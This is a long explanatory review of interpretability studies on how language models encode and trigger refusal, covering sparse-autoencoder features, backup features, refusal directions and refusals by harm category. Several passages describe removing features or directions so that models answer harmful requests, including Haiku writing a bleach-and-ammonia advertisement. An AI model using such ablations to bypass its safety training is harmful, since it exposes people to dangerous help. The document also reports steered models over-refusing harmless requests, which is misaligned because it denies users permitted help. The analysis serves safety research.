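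In the comments on their report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this is not a fair test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not produce a probe that generalises better, so the experiment tests whether classifiers based on a few concepts generalise well. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so a large gap between SAEs and a simple probe is still evidence against them. Another reader suggested that predicting the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a more revealing test. SAE features did well in Yeo and colleagues' test, which is close to this.

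Yeo and colleagues' dense probe may have been a weak baseline, though. It learned from examples in which harm and refusal coincided, whereas the shared features came from a search for causes of refusal. They do not report the obvious comparison with a probe that uses only the refusal direction, which needs no SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match several results that had at first seemed to favour SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that promising improvements repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

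SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set, Alpaca, contained questions. The team corrected the formatting before training their final probes. Zhao and colleagues also took their harmless instructions from Alpaca, and they measured harmfulness at the last token of the request, where a question mark would be. Punctuation could therefore explain some of the grouping they observed. It is less likely to explain their steering results, because the model's answer about harm changed while the text stayed the same.

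### How training data changes an SAE's features

The texts used to train an SAE also affect whether refusal seems to depend on words or on requests. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, with the same settings and the same amount of text. One was trained on the Pile, a collection of largely web text, and the other on real conversations with chatbots.

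A single feature from the chat SAE described the refusal direction better than 32 features from the web-text SAE. That feature was active mainly on the special tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-text feature most similar to the refusal direction was often active on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers thought it represented references to harm in general. Removing the chat feature's direction from the model reduced refusals more than removing the web-text feature's direction, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

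A researcher with only the web-text SAE might conclude that refusal in this model starts from alarming words, while one with the chat SAE for the same layer would see a response to harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because web text often mentions harm but rarely contains a person asking a chatbot for help with it. An SAE has a limited number of features, and using one to represent something rare brings little benefit.

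Yeo and colleagues used SAEs trained on pretrained models. If those SAEs were trained on few harmful requests, their features may be more closely tied to individual dangerous words than the model's own representation of harm is. The training texts seem to matter more than whether the SAE was trained on the pretrained or the chat model. Kissane and colleagues found that in Qwen, an SAE trained on the pretrained model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. But they tested only one small model and trained one SAE for each condition.

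To check whether the SAEs for Gemma suited a chat model, Yeo and colleagues trained the SAEs for five middle layers further on conversations. General measures of accuracy changed little, but the cosine between the reconstructed refusal direction and the true one rose from 0.86 to 0.98. At 0.86, about a quarter of the reconstructed vector's squared length lies outside the true direction (1 − 0.86² ≈ 0.26), compared with about 4% at 0.98.

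The researchers concluded that the original SAEs were good enough, and they did not repeat the division into harm and refusal features with the improved ones. Good overall accuracy is only weak evidence that an SAE has found the right individual features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features.

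## Features that switch on when others are removed

The traced refusals described so far depend on features that are active while the model processes the request. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found that inactive features can matter too. The study, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, covers Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same models in which Yeo and Prakash had separated harm features from refusal features.

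For each of 861 harmful prompts, the researchers searched for a set of SAE features whose removal would make the model answer instead of refusing. They started from features similar to the refusal direction and dropped those that hardly affected the probability of a reply beginning with "I". The search succeeded on about 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. The sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the same number of random active features ended no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma.

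Prakash and colleagues found that 77 of the 110 critical features in Llama, and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts concerned. Removing an inactive feature should do nothing, because its strength is already zero. The researchers therefore removed only the active features, but many of the refusals came back. The number of prompts on which the intervention worked fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

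They conclude that removing the active features lets some of the silent ones become active and sustain the refusal. They call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The name comes from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which reported that knocking out one attention layer made another have a larger effect, and left open whether features behave the same way.

### A backup in miniature

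Suppose feature A has a strength of 8 on a harmful request. Feature B would have a strength of 6, but A suppresses it, so B is inactive. The refusal signal is the sum of the two strengths, and the model refuses if the signal is at least 4. The numbers are invented.

| Features removed | A | B | Refusal signal | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 8 | Refuses |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | Refuses |
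| A | 0 | 6 | 6 | Refuses |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

Removing A lowers the signal by only 2, even though A supplied all of it, and removing B doesn't lower it at all. A researcher who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

An attribution graph of this refusal would include A but not B, which is inactive. The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku could omit backup features in the same way. Haiku wrote the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement once the researchers suppressed its danger features, so any backup for those features was too weak to preserve the refusal. But the graph cannot show whether weak backups exist.

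Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if researchers examine each component only in the intact model. They instead measure a component's effect twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed. In the example, the effect of removing B rises from 0 to 6 once A is gone.

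The test used GPT-2 small, an old model in which earlier researchers had identified the main components and the backups for a simple task. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing three main attention heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method ranked these backups well above other heads, with an AUROC of 0.94.

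### Interactions between features

An ordinary linear probe gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, so it cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another. Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine, which adds a term for every pair of features:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j.$$

Here *x* is the strength of a feature and *w* is its individual weight. The product of two strengths is zero unless both features are active, so the last sum can represent a danger that arises only when bleach and ammonia occur together. The machine learns a short list of numbers *v* for each feature and calculates each pair's weight from its two features' lists, because learning a separate weight for each of millions of pairs would require too much data.

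The researchers trained the machine to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then used it to find more features like those from the first search. In Llama, removing these features ended refusals on 57% of the prompts. Removing features chosen by the weights of a linear probe ended refusals on only 101 of the 861 prompts, about 12%. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal features interact in ways a weighted sum doesn't capture.

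That comparison favours the factorization machine, however, because its search, unlike the linear probe's, built on features already known to affect refusal. The machine also learned which combinations of features distinguish harmful prompts, and these may not be the combinations that determine whether the model refuses.

A more direct test removed only the newly found features. In Llama, this ended 330 of 372 refusals. It also switched off an average of 12% of the original features that had been active and weakened the rest by 81%. The two groups look more like parts of one chain, in which the original features depend on the new ones, than like backups for each other, because a backup should preserve the refusal when the other group fails. In Gemma, removing the new features ended only eight refusals and hardly affected the original features.

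### Why punctuation and programming?

Prakash and colleagues write that most of the features from the first search concern punctuation or programming, and that a smaller group concerns harm and violence. Their counts support this only if one ignores the features they could not group.

| Subject of the label | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 22 | 41 |
| Programming | 4 | 436 |
| Harm, violence or safety | 7 | 76 |
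| Sexual themes | 7 | 18 |
| Law | – | 182 |
| Morality | 3 | 50 |
| Support or guidance | 5 | 26 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | – |
| Scams or fraud | – | 10 |
| Miscellaneous | 59 | not counted |

In Llama, punctuation and programming account for 26 of the 110 features. In Gemma, they account for 477 of the 839 features that the researchers grouped. Gemma had too many labels to inspect individually, so the researchers searched them for words such as "code", which could also match a label about a legal code.

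Surprisingly, many features labeled as representing commas or software affect whether a model helps with a crime. One possible reason is that the labels are poor, since they are generated automatically from texts that may include few requests to a chatbot. Three people used the labels and example texts to judge which kinds of harm a sample of Llama's features represented, and their answers matched the features' actual activity on harmful prompts only 13% of the time.

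Another possibility is that the labels are correct but incomplete, because models can store information about a whole sentence at its punctuation marks. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 could still answer questions after researchers erased the vectors at nearly every position in its later layers, as long as the vectors at full stops and question marks remained. Without those, it did very badly. In Gemma, the punctuation vectors were enough at three layers, but they weren't necessary at any of the three. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) likewise reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowers performance. A "full stop" feature in a harmful request might therefore carry information about the request.

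That cannot explain most of the features that switch on in Llama. About 74% of them became active on special tokens, and 97% of those did so on the token that marks the beginning of the text. This token comes before the request, so its vector cannot contain information about what the user wants. A feature that switches on there is responding to the removal of other features, not to a danger in the request.

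In Gemma, the features switched on at a wider range of tokens, although the first token was again the most common, at 16%. Lieberum and colleagues left this token out when they trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, so the SAEs may represent its vector badly. A feature that appears active there may therefore not have its usual meaning.

Changing the first token can still affect the reply, because every later position can attend to it. Prakash and colleagues amplified the switched-on features at this token while giving Gemma harmless requests. At a low strength, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At a higher strength, it called meditation illegal and declined to answer. It also refused to explain how to make pasta. Llama did not refuse, but its answers broke down into repeated words, including "no". These features can push Gemma towards refusal, though the experiment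 does not show that they do so on ordinary harmful requests.

Removing the features may also have damaged the models more generally. On a large collection of general text, Llama's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 2.46 to 3.35, so the probability it gave to the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.4 on average. This is a large increase, although Prakash and colleagues describe the increase from removing features as slight. Removing the refusal direction left the loss unchanged. In Gemma, removing the features raised the loss only from 3.40 to 3.55.

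General damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because removing random active features had almost no effect on refusal. The researchers also used a classifier that detects harmful content, so that they would not mistake gibberish for compliance. But they do not report how much the random removals damaged the models. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control in GPT-2, removing other groups of heads chosen to cause about as much damage as removing the main heads. Removing those groups did not reveal the known backups.

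### Backups or counterweights

Even if compensation is real, it need not come from a mechanism that activates when another fails. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that compensation occurs in many models but is incomplete, varies between prompts and sometimes overshoots. Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. A model rescales its vectors to a standard size before later parts use them, so removing one contribution makes the others larger.

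Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is already present before anyone removes anything. They studied how four open models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers turned it down in steps. If later components only switched on after a failure, their contribution should stay the same at first and then rise. But 68 of the 81 components they measured followed a roughly straight line,

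$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where *E* is the component's contribution to the correct verdict and λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 normally, 0 when absent and −1 when reversed. If the component's own contribution is 1 and γ is −3, for example, it normally takes 2 away from the verdict. Once the signal is gone, it adds 1. It seems to come to the rescue, but it has only stopped pushing the other way. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights and found 52 of them. The other 16 reinforced the main signal.

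Something similar could make an SAE feature appear to switch on, because these features have thresholds that can make a small, steady change look sudden. If the threshold is 3 and a feature's underlying strength rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the SAE records a rise from 0 to 3.1. Removing the feature then takes away all 3.1 units, although only 0.2 are new. Ablating the silent features in Llama and Gemma could therefore have an effect even if those features did little to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues also found counterweights in GPT-2 small's name-completion task, where seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the straight line. However, nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on refusal.

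### How redundant is refusal?

Other studies from 2026 disagree about how much redundancy there is. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) compared attention and MLP components in four models. In Gemma-2-2B, blocking the refusal signal from about half of the components before a chosen layer had 88% of the effect of blocking it in the residual stream, so the remaining components evidently could not compensate. Blocking the signal from only the remaining components made the model comply with just 1.6% of harmful prompts. The researchers interpret the higher figure in Qwen3-4B, 34.6%, as a sign of more redundancy.

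*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) also finds little sign of simple backups in Gemma-2-2B. Silencing a single safety feature could end a refusal, but restoring one feature to its original strength brought the refusal back on only 27 of 182 prompts. The paper describes refusal as a distributed conjunction, meaning that several features must be active together. This is almost the opposite of redundancy, in which any one of several features would be enough. Gemma may have backups for some parts of the mechanism but not for others.

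Other studies offer stronger evidence of redundancy. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing the refusal direction measured at the end of the prompt ended only 4% of refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods for choosing which of a model's weights to edit to make it refuse. The two sets of weights overlapped by only 3–6%, yet editing either set produced refusals. This shows that there are many ways to add refusal to a model, but not that an existing refusal has a backup.

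Some of the redundancy may also lie outside the features. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that researchers could often restore a suppressed behaviour while keeping the targeted features suppressed. In the refusal experiment, the recovery came mainly from the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

Redundancy is compatible with both contextual weighing and keyword matching. A model could have two separate ways of judging what a user wants, or two word detectors, one for "bomb" and one for "explosive". A model with the two word detectors would keep refusing after a researcher disabled the one for "bomb", and it might also refuse some reworded requests, but it would still be matching words.

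Interactions between features do not settle the question either. In the example with A and B, B's contribution depends on A, which rules out a sum with fixed weights. But B depends only on whether another alarm is active, not on the user's purpose. A better test would use harmful requests on which A is inactive without intervention, along with harmless requests containing the same alarming words. If B were active on the harmful requests but not on the harmless ones, that would be evidence of a backup that responds to what the user is asking for.

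## How many kinds of danger combine into one refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses requests that involve very different dangers. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it cannot show whether the paths from those dangers join up. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also computed global weights, which are estimates of how strongly the transcoder's features influence one another regardless of the prompt.

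Following the weights backwards from a general harmful-request feature leads to features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer hacking. These danger features are mostly active on the kind of text used in pretraining, whether or not anyone is asking an assistant for help. Harmful-request features respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a human asks for something harmful in a dialogue. Following the weights forwards from them leads to refusal features deeper in the model. The sequence from danger to harmful request to refusal therefore seems to be common in Haiku, rather than specific to the bleach-and-ammonia prompt.

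The researchers also made attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark whose 44 categories include hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. They ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features were strongly connected to one another in the global weights and formed several loose clusters by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues take this to suggest that refusal is more complicated than a single classifier that adds up its inputs.

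Averaging favours features that many requests share. Suppose a feature for counterfeit money has an influence of 10 on two of the 200 prompts and zero on the rest, while a general feature has an influence of 1 on every prompt. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the counterfeiting feature ranks far lower even though its influence is ten times larger on the two prompts where it is active. The several dozen features are therefore mostly the shared part of the mechanism, and we can infer little from their number about how many particular dangers feed into it.

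### Concepts from pretraining, connections from fine-tuning

Lindsey and colleagues propose that Haiku learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them so that they activate general harmful-request features. If so, safety training only has to group requests for a backdoor, which the model has already learned about, with other requests to refuse. A model could also have learned about a danger and still help with it because fine-tuning never connected that danger to refusal.

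The main evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. However, a dictionary trained on few conversations may lack refusal features regardless of the model's connections. Kissane and colleagues' SAE, trained on web text, represented refusal poorly in a model that did refuse. A better test would apply the same dictionary to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the connections.

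Joad and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, which found substantial refusal in pretrained models. That work also found that refusal directions from chat models worked in pretrained models. This suggests that fine-tuning partly strengthens connections that already exist. Both accounts could be true of the same model if pretraining connects a few dangers to refusal and fine-tuning adds the rest.

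### Three ways to combine dangers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model represents weapons, drugs and secrecy, each with a strength from 0 to 10. It could add the strengths and refuse if the total is at least 9. It could instead refuse if any one strength is at least 7. Or it could refuse a particular combination of dangers, such as drugs and secrecy both being at least 3.

| Request | Weapons | Drugs | Secrecy | Adding up | Any one | Combination |
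|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a gangster film | 4 | 4 | 2 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Explain how an old missile in a museum worked | 8 | 0 | 0 | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Hide a sleeping pill in someone's drink | 0 | 3 | 4 | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Smuggle guns and drugs through customs | 9 | 6 | 7 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the combination rule handles all four requests sensibly. It would still fail on others, for example by refusing to help someone keep their antidepressant use private from colleagues. A model can therefore respond to combinations without weighing context.

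The model would refuse the request about smuggling under all three rules, so refusals of plainly harmful requests can't be used to tell the rules apart. The global weights aren't enough to do so either. Many danger features have a positive effect on harmful-request features, but whether one of them is enough depends on how strong its input is compared with the threshold. An average weight also obscures any connection whose strength changes with the rest of the request.

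Haiku does not always need several kinds of danger to refuse, because it refuses requests about bombs alone. But it does use at least one combination, since it has features that respond to bleach and ammonia as a mixture. Early features could detect particular combinations, and later ones could respond to any of many dangers. To tell whether the model adds up dangers or reacts to any single one, researchers would need requests with several mild dangers and no strong one, like the one about the gangster film. The studies of harm categories discussed below take their prompts from one category at a time.

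### Several directions and one control

If many dangers lead to the same refusal features, removing one direction might stop all of those refusals, as in the 2024 experiments. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions with the same effect. They used gradient descent to adjust random directions until removing one made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Training also penalised a direction if removing it changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

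This penalty reduced side effects. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the trained directions.

The researchers then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone consists of every direction

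$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the *b*'s are perpendicular to one another and the λ's are not all zero. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal, so the training used random mixtures of the *b*'s as well as the *b*'s themselves. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, sampling 256 directions from each cone to check them.

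A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one way of deciding to refuse. Let *x* and *y* be the activations along two perpendicular directions, and suppose the model refuses whenever *x* + *y* is at least 5. A harmful request has *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, so the model refuses it. If a researcher removes either direction, the sum falls to 3 and the model answers. Adding 5 units along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request. Mixtures of the two directions also work, so there is a two-dimensional cone, although the decision depends only on the sum *x* + *y*.

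Perpendicular directions may also affect each other, because a later layer can compute part of *y* from *x*. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for refusal directions where intervening on one leaves the others unaffected. They found directions that met this stricter condition and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This is good evidence for separate signals, but those signals could still feed into one total, as *x* and *y* do in the example. Gradient descent could also find directions that force a refusal but that the model rarely uses on its own, although this is less likely because removing a direction must also stop refusals.

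Joad and colleagues also found different directions but a single control when they compared kinds of refusal. Their eleven categories include crime and hate speech, but also incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests that only look unsafe. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each category. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category typically had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so the differences between categories were not just sampling noise.

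The directions nevertheless had similar effects when the researchers steered with them, though some needed more strength than others. At a strength of 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction from requests that treat the model as human needed a strength of 60 to reach 100% and 66%. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, because refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together whichever direction they amplified.

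Removing the directions gave a very different result. The table shows the percentage of refused prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Treating the model as human | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A shared component could explain why steering worked so much better than removal. Suppose the model refuses when a shared component *c* is at least 4, and a category's direction points halfway between *c* and a component specific to that category, so it is (0.71, 0.71). Steering with 10 units of this direction adds 7.1 to *c*, which is enough to cause a refusal. If a refused request has the activation (10, 0), removing the category direction leaves (5, −5), so *c* is still 5 and the model still refuses. Removing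 a direction averaged over many categories takes away much more of *c*, because the category-specific parts tend to cancel and the average points more nearly along *c*.

The 1.8% figure for Gemma calls for caution because Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction made refusals collapse on several sets of unsafe prompts. That statement is based on separate tests for each category, while the table uses a common pool of prompts. But the paper's main text does not explain why the results differ so much.

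### How much do the categories share?

Yeo and colleagues found a small set of features that mattered in every category they studied. Joad and colleagues looked for shared features on a larger scale. In three layers of Gemma, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 for each category.

Joad and colleagues report that 878 features appeared in all eleven lists at layer 9. This cannot be right, because their pairwise comparison shows two lists with only 787 features in common. The overlap is still large, since two random lists of 1,000 features would share about 61. But lists this long may include many features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. In the layer-20 SAE that Khindkar and Povarova used for the same model, only about 91 features are active on a typical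 token. Joad and colleagues describe their long lists as a diagnostic and used only ten features per category for steering.

The labels of the highest-ranked features are more informative about what the categories might share. The labelling model named one feature "malware and doxxing requests" based on prompts about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" based on prompts for tasks the language model cannot do. These subjects have little in common except that the language model should decline both, so the feature may be more closely related to refusal than to any kind of danger.

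Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, measured overlap without an SAE across five categories in Llama-3.1-8B, namely crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. For each category, they scored the output channels of the MLPs, each of which adds a varying multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. They ran the model on a harmful request followed by the beginning of a refusal, then on the same request followed by the beginning of a helpful answer. A channel scored highly if replacing its contribution in the first run with its contribution in the second would change the model's next-token predictions a lot.

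Kasliwal and colleagues kept the top 20% of channels for each category and compared each pair of sets using the Jaccard index, the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.571 across the ten pairs and ranged from 0.540 to 0.609. An index of 0.571 means that two sets of the same size share about 73% of their channels. Two random sets of this size would share about 20%, for an index of 0.11. They conclude that the categories rely largely on one shared network.

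Their comparison may measure how the model writes refusals more than how it recognises danger. The request comes first and is identical in both runs, and attention cannot use later words, so each channel has the same values on the request's words in both runs. A channel that detects fraud on those words would therefore receive no score for doing so. Only the words after the request differ, and the refusal openings came from the same collection for all five categories.

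The selected channels are also concentrated in layers 1–6 and the final layer, 31, which together contain about 22% of the model's MLP channels. If each set included most of the channels in those layers, the sets would overlap heavily even if the choice within a layer had little to do with the category. Comparing them with random sets that have the same number of channels in each layer would better show how surprising 0.571 is.

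Kasliwal and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse one category more often while changing only the selected channels. After training on crime, refusals of SORRY-Bench prompts rose from 50% to 90% for health advice and from 65% to 100% for a set of legal and related requests. This suggests the categories share something that fine-tuning can strengthen. But training may spread refusal to other categories whichever channels it changes. Refusals of crime requests rose from 42.2% to 83.6% when the researchers changed the selected channels, and still rose to 65% when they changed the lowest-scoring channels instead. They ran each experiment with only one random seed.

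Khindkar and Povarova compared refusals that have less in common. Gemma declines both to explain how to make sarin, a nerve agent, and to reveal its hidden instructions. At layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter model, the direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions has a cosine similarity of 0.252 with the direction that separates questions about the model itself from ordinary questions.

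The researchers then removed the 250 SAE features most associated with each category. Without the harm features, the model refused 55% of harmful requests, down from 100%, but still refused every question about itself. Without the self-reference features, it refused 35% of questions about itself, down from 100%, but still refused 95% of harmful requests. Removing random features changed neither rate.

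The fall to 35% exaggerates how much more the model revealed. A separate language-model judge distinguished formal refusals from evasive answers, which avoid the question more softly. Removing the self-reference features lowered formal refusals from 65% to 40%, but evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%, so only 10% of responses were neither. The features seem to affect how Gemma avoids the question more than whether it does. Each category had only 20 test prompts, so these percentages are rough.

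### From detecting harm to writing a refusal

Two kinds of refusal could depend on separate circuits, or on two classifiers that activate the same refusal mechanism. Khindkar and Povarova tried to distinguish these possibilities by removing harm features and self-reference features at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma's 42 layers. They scored the answers for compliance from 0 to 5. Removing the harm features raised the score on harmful requests by only 0.05 at layer 9, but by 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Removing the self-reference features raised the score on questions about the model by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 at the same layers.

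The researchers think the different patterns favour separate circuits, but two classifiers could work at different depths and still lead to a shared mechanism. The layer 31 result gives some support to this alternative, because removing the harm features there also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65, compared with 0.05 at layer 20. The leading harm features at layer 9 concern step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concern apologies and warnings, which are useful for either kind of refusal. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the self-reference features at layer 20 includes zero.

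Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a clearer separation by depth in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Multilingual models sometimes refuse a request in English but answer it in another language. To find out whether Sarvam failed to recognise the harm in such cases, the researchers translated harmful requests and matching harmless ones into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

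The model apparently did recognise harmful requests across languages. In layer 11 of 19 (numbered from 0), the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was almost the same in every language. The cosine similarity was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. A probe could identify a prompt's language 99.6% of the time in layer 1 but only 40% in layer 11. This result could come from a model that adds up concepts, but not from a list of English words.

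Kompella and Mahajan compared the residual stream on refused and answered requests. The difference between the two was quite different in direction from the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 in every layer. Its length grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18. They conclude that the model detects harm in the middle layers and writes the refusal late. Part of the growth may reflect the unusually large vectors in layer 18, but vector length does not affect the cosine.

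They next added the harm direction in layer 10 during a single pass through the model, and converted the residual stream at each depth into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a refusal token rose by a factor of about 5.5 in layer 10, but the factor was under 2 by layer 14, and the increase had disappeared by the output. When they instead added the direction at every step of generation, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests.

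Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model assembles a refusal over the course of generation. The failure of the single pass is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the refusal token had a probability of only about 2 in 10<sup>17</sup> at Sarvam's output before they added anything. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a refusal would normally come much later, and the effect of a brief intervention at the start could easily fade. The result may not apply to models such as Gemma 2, which reply without reasoning first. The researchers checked other parts of their account in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it does not write out its reasoning, so the evidence for the claim about generation comes only from Sarvam.

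The final step in Sarvam also involves opposing effects. In layer 18, the experts pushed towards refusal (estimated effect +9.5) and attention pushed against it (−8.9). Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only one of 35 harmless ones. The attention output may hold back refusals in general. The study does not show that it represents an innocent purpose, so the opposing effects may not be a balance between reasons for and against helping.

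The experts also became more specific to each language in later layers. The researchers listed the ten experts most associated with harm in each layer and compared the English lists with those for the Indian languages. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, fell from 0.43 in layer 11 to 0.03 in layer 18. The model can therefore recognise the same danger in two languages but depend on different experts to turn that recognition into a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan describe this only as a candidate explanation for why the model refuses in one language and not the other.

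A refusal also becomes simpler towards the output because the choice between two replies is simple. To choose between "I" and "Here", a model compares the scores of the two tokens. Apart from a final rescaling, each score is the dot product of the last residual vector *h* with a fixed vector *u* for that token, and the difference is

$$(u_{\text{I}} - u_{\text{Here}}) \cdot h.$$

One direction in the last layer therefore always controls this choice, even if earlier layers processed the request in great detail. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is more informative because it also works in earlier layers. But the same reasoning applies once any layer has written a signal for refusal to the residual stream. Removing that signal stops the refusal, however complex the computation that produced it.

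A model's activations can encode the kind of danger as well as a general refusal signal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) takes a single refusal score from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. It also trains a simple classifier on the vectors at that position to sort harmful prompts into ten categories. On 982 new prompts, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.497 with shuffled category labels. The model may use this category information to explain its refusal, or may not use it at all.

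A single refusal control can also respond to different things in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares four models and finds that refusal responds to harm in two of them, although only the evidence for OLMo, an open model, comes from interventions. In the third, refusal responds to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth is unclear. A question about a moral dilemma that endangers nobody might therefore strengthen the refusal signal in one model and leave it unchanged in another.

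## The Assistant role and the user's stated purpose

A model can refuse a harmless question. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it cannot find a record of him. Claude declines by default unless it recognises a name, and this default comes from features for the conversation itself, whatever the user asks about. It is therefore a good starting point for studying what affects refusal besides the subject of a request.

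### Questions that Haiku cannot answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without marking them as part of a conversation. Haiku continued with "Pickleball", as one would expect from a model trained to continue text. When a user asked for Batkin's sport in one word, Haiku began with "I apologize".

In the attribution graph for that apology, sports features make the name of a sport more likely, but "can't answer" features make the apology more likely and have the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant lacks information or questions a premise. Their input comes partly from features that are active on user-assistant conversations in general, and partly from features for unfamiliar names. A general feature for first names helps activate the unfamiliar-name features, so Haiku seems to treat any name as unfamiliar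 until something counteracts this.

For Michael Jordan, known-answer and known-entity features inhibit the "can't answer" features. To illustrate with invented numbers, the conversation might add 3 to the input of the "can't answer" features, an unfamiliar name might add 2, and a known answer might subtract 8. The input would then be 5 for Batkin, which is enough to produce an apology, and −5 for Jordan.

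The researchers tested this account on questions about four people. They asked for the sport of the first two. They also asked for one paper by Josh Batson, a researcher on the study, and one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher.

| Person | Change to Haiku's features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate known-answer features | Names a sport, seemingly at random |
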